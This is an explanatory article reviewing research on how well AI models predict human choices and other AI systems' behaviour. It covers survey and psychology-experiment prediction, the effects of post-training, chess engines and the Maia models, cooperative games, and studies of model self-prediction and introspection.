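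Ziems and colleagues then tested whether generally capable models also predict people better, using 35 existing base models with up to 70 billion parameters. General ability explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted survey answers from Canada, but only 6 per cent for Pakistan and 8 per cent for Myanmar. The strength of this relationship in each region had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 with how often the names of the region's largest cities appeared in a sample of web text.

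More computing power still steadily reduced the error for Myanmar among the 85 controlled models. But the low figure shows that a developer can make a model much better at general tests without making it reliably better at predicting people it has read little about.

Ziems and colleagues' estimate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with about 83 times the computing power seems too optimistic. They assume that the error starts at 0.48 and falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate it would soon fall below zero, which is impossible for this measure, so the improvement has to slow down at some point. If the same slope describes a scaling law of the form above, 83 times the computing power would reduce the error to about 0.16, which is a large improvement but not a nearly perfect prediction.

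For at least a third of the tasks in the psychological experiments, the researchers do not expect scale alone to improve predictions. On one task, in which the rewards of different options were related, more computing power did not improve predictions. On seven others, models with lower error did not reliably make more correct predictions. Scaling also did not bring the models closer to people's aversion to risk, which agrees with Liu's results on gambles.

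One possible explanation is that small models cannot pick up these behaviours from a prompt but could learn them from examples. To check this, Ziems and colleagues trained models of 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on the experiments and looked at five of the tasks that had scaled worst. Larger models did significantly better on only one of them. Larger models did significantly better on two tasks that had scaled well after the same training, so the method could detect an improvement.

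Accuracy is also a crude measure when people are divided, because even a forecaster who knows the exact share of people who choose each option will guess many individual choices wrong. A model could get much better at forecasting these shares while its accuracy hardly changed, so some of the flat results may understate what the larger models had learned.

The study covers only base models and multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show how well a reasoning model would do or whether scale helps predict what someone will say in conversation. Its largest controlled models are also tiny by current standards, and its forecasts assume that the trends continue well beyond that size.

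### Why post-training narrows the answers

Training rewards base models and assistants for different things. A base model does best when its probabilities match how often people make each choice, so if 70 per cent of writers took the $3, it should give that choice a probability of 70 per cent.

In post-training, the model usually earns a reward for each answer. Its average reward is highest if it always gives the best-rated answer, even when that answer is only slightly better than the others. Developers limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the base model's odds of one answer over another by e^(a/b), where a is the first answer's reward advantage and b is the weight of the penalty. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, odds of 70 to 30 for the $3 over the gamble become about 127 to 1, and the large minority who gamble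 nearly disappears from the model's answers.

This is also what Hu and colleagues mean when they call post-training "mode-seeking". It penalises a model only slightly for leaving out a less favoured answer, but heavily for giving answers that earn a poor reward. This narrowing is useful in an assistant, since someone who asks for the capital of Australia wants to be told Canberra every time, even though some people believe it is Sydney. But the model then has more trouble predicting how a crowd's answers will divide.

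Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved SimBench scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions post-training made the predictions worse. For a question with two answers, predictions began to get worse at a split of about 76 to 24. The example with 70 per cent taking the $3 falls within the range where they got worse.

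Overall, post-training still helped the larger models on SimBench, because it made them better at following the instruction to predict a group. The researchers estimate that this improvement raised scores by about 6.5 points, while the loss of variety lowered them by about 1.7.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training overall made models worse at predicting what people do in psychological experiments. They gave base models and their post-trained versions transcripts from Psych-201, a collection of such experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' next responses. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in nearly every comparison, whether the post-training was for following instructions,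 reasoning or handling images.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured predictions differently. Hu and colleagues had the post-trained models state a percentage for each option, but took the base models' predictions from their next-word probabilities. Binz and colleagues scored every model on the probabilities it gave to individual responses. An assistant may nearly always take the $3 when continuing someone's transcript and still be able to report that 30 per cent of people gamble. Post-training seems to harm a model's ability to act like a varied population more than its ability to describe one.

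Lost variety is only part of the explanation, because post-training also changes which answer a model gives the highest probability. Binz and colleagues found that these top answers matched people's choices less often after post-training. If post-training had only raised the probability of the answers that were already on top, they would have matched as often as before. The damage was greatest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People reason with rules of thumb that a base model may have picked up, and later training for correct answers may overwrite them.

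The gap has widened over time. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the average effect of instruction training was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. These effects are small by the usual conventions in psychology, but they go in the direction we would expect if predictive training improves a model of people and rewards for correct answers interfere with it.

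### Centaur

Post-training need not have this effect if it rewards predicting people. In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The training counted only errors in predicting those choices, not the rest of the text.

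Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choices these people made. The original Llama gave them 56 per cent, and the specialised models that psychologists had developed for each kind of experiment gave them 57 per cent. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Even without special training, the original Llama almost matched the specialised models on average.

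Centaur also did better than Llama in situations that were new to it. It had trained on an experiment in which people choose spaceships to search for treasure, and it predicted people well in a version with magic carpets. It also predicted them well in a task with three options, though it had trained on similar tasks only with two options or with more than three. Its weakest result was on logic questions based on an American law school admission test, where its error was 1.65, compared with Llama's 1.92. If the questions had five options, as is usual on that test, random guessing would have had an error of 1.61.

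In another test, Centaur had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in simple economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent about the artificial agent. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because human participants had shown the same pattern. A faithful simulation of people has to be bad at whatever people are bad at, including modelling machines. Making an AI system more like a person may therefore make it worse at understanding non-human minds.

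### What Centaur was using

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's earlier choices rather than from the problems they faced. For example, someone who has pressed the same button five times in a row may be likely to press it again, whatever the button does. When Xie and Zhu removed the task and left the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

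Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the buttons people had pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions and with the order to answer J, and on two tasks with only the button presses.

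Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test with the false instructions is weak evidence for this, because the transcript still showed the participant's earlier choices, which were not always J. Anyone predicting the participant's next choice should have ignored the order to press J too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of the instructions.

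The result with only the button presses is more troubling because it resembles the case of Clever Hans, who gave right answers without using the question. Patterns in a person's choices are still real information about that person, and a forecaster can fairly use them. But Centaur's success in long experiments is a poor guide to how well it will predict people when it has no earlier choices to use, such as a stranger facing the $3 and the gamble for the first time.

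Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. The closest thing to a reply is in the later study of post-training, where Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data. The average improvement was 0.28 standard deviations, larger than the harm they found from ordinary post-training.

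SimBench is an independent test whose questions stand alone, so a model sees no earlier choices by the same person. Centaur still did better than the base model. This suggests it learned something beyond patterns in sequences of button presses, although the gambling problems in SimBench were also part of its training. But Centaur scored only 8.5, while the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model scored 16.6. Centaur did well on questions that divided people, and the assistant did well on questions where people agreed, so combining the two kinds of training might produce a better simulator.

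Other critics object to treating prediction as understanding. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, point out that nothing in Centaur enforces the basic limits of human cognition, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. These objections concern the inner state behind the behaviour, so they don't count against Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments. But they are a reason to distrust it on unfamiliar ones, where a model that is right for the wrong reasons is most likely to fail.

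### A much smaller rival

Two of Centaur's creators have since built a model that outperforms it without any general knowledge. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes this model, CORE, which combines a few established principles from psychology. CORE stores associations in a stack of memories, lets them fade, and records only what it failed to predict. How much it stores and forgets depends on the context. It has about a hundred thousand times fewer parameters than Centaur and was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

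CORE predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Binz and Schulz also ran CORE as a simulated participant to see whether its choices showed the effects the original studies had found in people. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects, including all 11 in experiments on how people explore unfamiliar options. It did worst on language and social judgement, reproducing 7 of 12, probably because people bring outside knowledge to those tasks.

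The comparison favours CORE, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that general capability matters little for predicting people. CORE was trained on other participants in the same 137 experiments, drawn from Psych-201, whereas Centaur was trained on an earlier and smaller collection. An ordinary small network with the same training as CORE also beat Centaur overall, so training on these particular experiments probably explains much of CORE's lead. Training on the specific task also helped the small model BERT predict people's judgements of language models.

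Generally capable models can also help write theories of human behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model looks at examples of people's behaviour and writes a short program to explain it. Rmus and colleagues (2025) found that these programs predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur and the best models designed by psychologists. A model that projects its own way of thinking onto people when asked directly what they will do may still be able to write an accurate theory of them, which others can then read and test.

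### One particular person

To predict which people will take the $3, and not just that 70 per cent of them will, researchers have tried to build digital twins, which are simulations of particular people based on interviews, questionnaires or records of their past behaviour. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues as evidence that language models can simulate a person's opinions, personality and decisions with high fidelity, given enough information about them.

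Giving a model a short description of a person barely changes how well it predicts what that person will do. Binz and colleagues added information about each participant to the transcripts in Psych-201, including age, gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. It was no larger in experiments on child development, where age is known to make a difference. Such descriptions can make a model's answers look more human across a whole population without making them more accurate for the individuals in it.

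This test was harder because the models were also given each participant's earlier choices in the experiment. Once someone has turned down ten gambles, knowing that they are 35 and Canadian does little to improve a prediction. The description might have helped more if it had been the only information about the participant.

SimBench found that models did worse when asked about people of a certain religion, income or age than when asked about the whole population. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but by only 1.2 points for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed, so the drop would be smaller on an average question. A model may correctly predict that devout people answer differently but get the size of the difference wrong, for example by exaggerating it into a stereotype.

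A long record of the same person should be more useful. Ziems and colleagues tested this with Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that questioned the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. They gave the models a person's answers from the earlier rounds and had them predict an answer from 2019. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 per cent however large the models became.

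Some of the remaining error comes from people's unpredictability rather than flaws in the models. Eight years passed between the last two rounds, and nobody could have foreseen every divorce, illness or new job from the earlier answers. People are inconsistent even over a few days, as Tversky and Kahneman's students were when they valued the same gambles twice. So a fair test of a digital twin compares its accuracy with how well the person's own earlier answers predict the later ones. A twin that matched 70 per cent of someone's answers would be excellent if the person repeated only 75 per cent of them, but mediocre if the person repeated 95 per cent.

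## Games: playing well and predicting people

In a game, researchers can score the same program on how often it wins and how often it correctly predicts a person's move. Both scores are exact, and online records contain millions of moves by people of every level. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about twenty years. If being good at a task meant knowing how others do it, these programs should predict human moves very well.

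### Predicting chess moves

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using games from Lichess, a free chess site where player ratings average about 1500. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Dropping the openings and hurried moves left about 500,000 positions in each band. For each position, they compared the engine's choice with the person's, usually out of twenty or more legal moves.

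Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, calculates what could follow each possible move. It chose the same move as the person 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Chess sites weaken Stockfish for beginners by limiting how far ahead it looks. A version weakened this way may lose as often as a beginner does, but it doesn't make the same mistakes. The version that looked furthest ahead, by fifteen moves, gave the best predictions at almost every skill level, although it plays far better than the people it was predicting. Looking further ahead did not always help, since looking one move ahead worked better than looking five ahead. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones.

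Skill probably helps with prediction because people are trying to play good moves, and the good move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. But the benefit levels off, since the versions that looked 11, 13 and 15 moves ahead predicted people almost equally well despite differing a lot in strength.

Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, also predicted people's moves better as it grew stronger. An early version matched at most 26 per cent of their moves, and the strongest matched 46 per cent. But an engine chooses the same move whoever is playing, so it fails Premack and Woodruff's check of whether predictions change when the actor does. One version of Leela matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

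McIlroy-Young and his colleagues then trained the kind of network that Leela uses on human games, to predict the next move instead of to win. They made nine versions of this model, called Maia, one for each rating band, and trained each on 12 million games. Each version they report in detail was most accurate for players near its own level, with a best accuracy between 51 and 53 per cent. Even in the worst mismatch, when the version for the 1900s predicted players in the 1100s, it was right 46 per cent of the time, as good as either engine's best result. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

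Stockfish and Leela were designed to choose strong moves, not to predict human ones. Using an engine's own choice as a forecast of a person's move is projection, and these results show how well projection works in chess. They don't rule out that a strong player could also be a good predictor.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Its successor, Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicted 57.1 per cent of moves correctly on a different test, made up of 884,049 positions from fast games. On that test, the original Maia scored 51.6 per cent, Maia-2 scored 52.0 and the language model GPT-3.5 scored 53.7. GPT-3.5 may have done better than Maia-2 because it, like Maia-3, was given the earlier moves of each game, while Maia-2 was not. No program could come close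 to 100 per cent because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

Monroe and colleagues also used their new network design in the chess engine Leela. It raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. So the same design improved both a model that predicts people's moves and an engine that beats people, though the two were trained to do different things.

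### When looking ahead helps

Looking ahead makes a chess engine play much better, but it made Maia worse at predicting human moves. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia explore a few continuations before predicting a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Presumably the search was finding good moves that ordinary players miss.

Search does less harm to the prediction of human moves when it is kept close to human play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) penalised the search for departing from moves to which a network trained on human games assigned high probability. This resembles the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its base model in post-training. In chess and Go, the network combined with search predicted people better than the network alone, and won more than 85 per cent of its games against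 it.

Very strong players calculate a long way ahead, so an engine should be more useful for predicting them. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Maia-3 propose 16 moves and Stockfish score them, then trained a small network to combine the two. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The engine helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided, which suggests that the player had calculated too.

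Carlson found almost no improvement for players rated below 2800, but he had run the engine on few of their positions, so this is weak evidence about them. The result for the strongest players comes from only 105 people. Before Carlson filtered the data, at least 76 per cent of the decisions in that group came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. If some people who secretly use engines remained in the data, Stockfish would look like a better predictor of human play than it is.

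### Imitating a weak player

Maia-2 can imitate a player who overlooks an attack on the queen. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network still represents the attack internally when it plays the bad move.

They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting and the best move at its highest. Then they trained probes to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, from the network's internal numbers. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the beginner and expert settings. A probe trained at one setting also worked at the others.

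Next, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal numbers into a choice of move. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when the new layer had trained only on internal numbers from the highest setting. The information needed for the better move was therefore present at the beginner settings, in much the same form as at the expert ones.

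These figures overstate how much chess knowledge the network has when it plays badly. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the low settings fail and the high ones succeed, so 14.4 per cent is not typical of the network's play. They also trained a separate output layer for each concept and tested it on positions where that concept mattered. On other positions, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original. Choosing the right layer gives the network a hint, a little like telling a beginner to check whether the queen is safe, which would help many beginners find the right move too.

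Other evidence shows that the rating setting changes more than the last step. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that probes could read Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position less accurately from Maia-2 at low settings than at high ones. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off parts of an eight-layer version of Maia-3 one at a time and measured how much each mattered when one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the setting rose from 700 to 2500, the important parts were on average half a layer to nearly a whole layer deeper in the network. The network seems to keep the basic facts about the board at every setting but evaluate and process them differently.

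A beginner who loses a queen has probably not noticed the threat, though this is inferred rather than measured. If the beginner did miss it, Maia-2 is like Yudkowsky's actress, because it correctly predicts the blunder without copying the state of mind that caused it.

The difference would matter to a chess teacher who used Maia-2 as a simulated pupil. It could show which positions will cause trouble, but not whether the pupil needs to learn what a threat looks like or only to remember to check for one. Jiao and colleagues draw a similar lesson for education and caution that language models told to act like novices may not work the same way.

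### Cooking with a stranger

Stockfish can beat every human player even though it chooses the same move as they do less than half the time. It can win without predicting them well because an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why predicting people badly does more harm in a team. In their competitive example, a program picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the program tries for 8 points, which requires its partner to make the matching choice, but the partner chooses wrongly and they get 1.

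To test this, Carroll and colleagues simplified the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup on a dish, as many times as they can. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves (self-play), and others learned in small groups of similar agents. A third kind practised with a simple imitation of a person. For each kitchen, the imitation was built from half of about 16 recorded human games.

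Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. Agents that had practised with the imitation person scored significantly higher than the other two kinds. They did clearly better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The analysis left out games in which people did not cooperate, for example by deliberately getting in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

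In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of the two pots. It waited for its human partner to take soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the agents did less badly with people than with simulated partners. The self-play agents were also poor at predicting people's next actions, and the simple imitation model was much better.

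Even the agents trained with a model that imitated human players had learned little about people. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested Carroll's agents and found that leaving plates on several counters was enough to disrupt their play. Some agents stood in a corner, while others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

### Variety instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clumsy, unpredictable partner forces an agent to cope with many situations, and this variety might matter more than the partner's resemblance to a person. They thought this unlikely, but later experiments suggest that variety alone helps a good deal.

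In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. When it played with each of 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored higher on average than an expert human partner did. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and included partners at early, middle and late stages of their own training. Their agent also had to predict how the kitchen would look a moment later, which depends partly on what the other cook does.

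Zhang and colleagues tested this agent and five others with 73 people in two kitchens where this agent had not trained. It scored highest, although it had never seen a person play. It also predicted its human partner's moves (up, down, left, right or staying put) more accurately than chance. Skilled players were easier to predict. The other five agents didn't use human data either, so the experiment doesn't show that variety is better than learning from people.

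Training an agent with varied partners helps only if the partners differ in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice and tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained to score points all make onion soup, however much they differ in other ways. An agent that has practised only with them has never met a partner with a different goal, so it will spoil the soup of a person who dislikes onions and is collecting tomatoes.

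### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory by forming alliances and betraying them. Most of this research uses a version in which players cannot send messages and have to cooperate through their moves alone. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) used more than 150,000 human games to train a network to play this version.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by playing against itself, without any human games. In a two-player version, DORA was better than any person. In the full game, a single DORA among agents trained on human games did no better than average. A single human-trained agent among copies of DORA lost by a wide margin.

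DORA had learned to play well against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in seven-player Diplomacy, because the other players may cooperate in ways that leave out a newcomer who doesn't know their conventions. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players need allies much less, so the number of players is not the whole explanation.

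The pattern also appeared in an earlier agent, from 2019, that improved by self-play. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), it grew stronger among other self-play agents and weaker among agents that imitated people. In both cases, programs trained on human games stood in for people, so this is indirect evidence about how the agents would fare with real players.

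Combining human data with search also worked well in Diplomacy. With the right penalty, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation, and won 1.4 times as often against the best existing programs.

### Language models as partners

These games show that a program can reach superhuman skill without learning how people play, if nothing in its training depends on people. This applies less to language models, because they are trained on human writing, which includes accounts of how people play games.

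In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked recent language models to write programs that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours to write and improve its program, and could test it only by pairing it with itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs.

In one kitchen from a harder version of *Overcooked*, ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 points when paired with themselves and 36 when paired with agents from other training runs. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 with themselves and 196 with one another, and those written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 and 191. Programs by different models also worked well together, while those by weaker models cooperated less well. General capability does seem to help here, much as larger models are better at predicting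 survey answers.

However, two language models are not very different from each other. They were trained on much of the same text and may settle on the same conventions for that reason, so a model that assumes its partner is like itself will often be right. The models had probably not just memorised solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new ones.

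A better test of whether the programs play well with people is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with bots trained on human games, so no people took part in this test either. The bots average 23.8 points out of 25 when they play with each other. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.3 with them, about the same as the best earlier method, which had learned without human data.

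The results were very different with a bot that follows written conventions popular among human players. The earlier method scored only 5.2, and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9. When the researchers gave the model the written conventions, its programs scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. A language model can read such a document and turn it into a program, which a player trained only by self-play cannot do. The written conventions did not help Claude Fable 5.1 with the bots trained on real games, perhaps because many people don't play by them.

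Chirra and colleagues also changed the goal, asking the models to write programs that scored as highly as possible with copies of themselves. The more capable models again got higher scores, but now their programs had a larger gap between their scores with a copy and with a stranger. With this goal, the more capable models developed more specialised private conventions, the same problem that the self-play agents had in Carroll's kitchens.

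## How well AI systems predict other AI systems

A language model that writes a program to cooperate with a copy of itself can assume that the copy will think as it does. This projection should work with an exact copy but may fail with a different model. It isn't obvious whether a more capable model or a more similar one would better predict that different model. Researchers have compared the two by having models predict themselves, closely related models and unrelated models.

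### Privileged access

A system has privileged access if it has information about its own workings that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, describe a case without privileged access. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

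The standard test comes from *Looking inward*, a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues. Researchers record how model A responds to many prompts. They train both A and a second model, B, to predict those responses, then have both predict how A will respond to new prompts. Both have learned from the same evidence, so if A does better, it must have something that B lacks. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same training could predict it.

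A might predict its own answers better than B does simply by working out what it would answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's result fits this explanation, as Binder and colleagues had already said. Asked whether it would take $45 or gamble, A can make the choice and report it. If B does the same, it will report its own choice, which predicts A's well only if the two models choose alike. A's apparent self-knowledge may therefore be projection, which works best when a model is predicting itself.

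If model A predicts its own behavior better than model B does, a test with only those two models also cannot show whether A has a special advantage in predicting itself or B does worse because it is less similar to A. Song, Hu and Mahowald addressed this in an earlier paper, *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language*, and found that models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones but had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

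In the later study, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. When the researchers compared clearly high and clearly low settings, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged that of other models, and no better than chance.

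This is only weak evidence against privileged access, because when every predictor performs at chance, the test cannot show an advantage from either similarity or capability. Temperature is also an odd thing to ask about, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can therefore detect it only from the resulting words, which any other reader can also see.

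### Explaining what happens inside a model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with its close relatives and with a much larger model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and four other models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, which are patterns in its internal numbers that respond to particular inputs. For example, a good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names".

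They then tested the models on features that were not in the training data, and on the harder task of describing the target's whole internal state at a single word. In the table below, the feature score, out of 100, measures how closely a description matched a reference description. The whole-state score is a correlation that measures how well a description predicted where in a text the target's internal numbers would fit the same pattern.

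| Model giving the explanation | Similarity of its internal numbers to the target's | Score for features | Score for whole states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 0.21 |

A model's similarity to the target predicted its accuracy here, but its capability did not. Llama-3.1-70B is much more capable than the target, but on whole states it scored below the 0.39 achieved by a simple method that copied the description of the most similar feature in the training data. The target's two close relatives did about as well as the target on features, so the family shared the advantage on that task.

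Singh and colleagues object that this kind of advantage is a by-product of the design and so is not evidence of introspection. A model processes its own internal numbers in their usual form, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. The results for the 70B model support the objection, since much of its difficulty was in reading the numbers rather than understanding what they meant. Its score for whole states was only 0.13 when it had to learn the translation from scratch, but rose to 0.34 when Li and colleagues gave it a translation trained in advance.

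Capability seems to help when two models share the same form. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, the model's own descriptions scored 43, those of its instruction-trained version scored 57, and those of the unrelated Llama-3.1-8B scored 34. Li and colleagues think the abilities gained in instruction training mattered more here than the slight loss of similarity.

The objection applies less to another of Li's experiments, in which the predictors saw only text and had no internal numbers to translate. The target, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the predictors had to say how its answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 83 per cent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen were right 58 per cent of the time. But Qwen could have succeeded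 by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. If Llama did the same, it would get only its own answer, which might differ from Qwen's.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for privileged access without using a rival predictor. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, more often than the other models tested. Someone reading only the prompt could not have known that anything had been added.

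Singh and colleagues suspected that models in such experiments notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its internal numbers. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, so their results show only that a model can pass Lindsey's test without recognising what has happened to it. Noticing an injected thought would not, however, help a model predict what a different model will do.

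### Predicting responses to everyday prompts

Multiple-choice questions with hints are a narrow test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a predictor can tell if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and it takes most of its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. In one, a user wants an explanation of a program that contains the function randomNum(max, min). Google's Gemma-3-27B gives the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. An AI agent edited the prompt and collected new responses. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

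Karvonen and colleagues ran the standard test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training both models on the same 23,944 examples of each target's behaviour. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each target, the model predicting itself did no better than the other model. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model from a different company, did about as well or slightly better without this training, by reading the conversation. In this test, similarity to the target gave no measurable advantage, and greater capability made up for the lack of training.

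This conflicts with Li's result for hints, which came from essentially the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, and note that Binder and colleagues also found none with hints. They also suggest that a model may need far more data when the questions are so varied, because it first has to learn how the target generally behaves. Another possible reason is that a model can easily answer a multiple-choice question again without the hint, but can't easily work through a long explanation of a program in the single step it has before saying yes or no.

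Without training, some models were very poor at predicting themselves. Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, even when the answer would have stayed the same. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about fifty times larger, rarely predicted a change, even when the hint had decided its answer. There was a similar weakness in Ackerman's game, where models that did not reason in writing were worst at recognising their own ignorance.

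Access to another model's internal state did not help much either. When Opus 4.8 predicted how edits would affect Gemma's behaviour, it was correct for 73 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74 per cent of those that did not. Karvonen and colleagues then gave Opus three tools for reading Gemma's internal numbers, and none improved its predictions overall. With a tool that describes the numbers in words, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent on the edits that changed the behaviour and rose to 81 per cent on the others.

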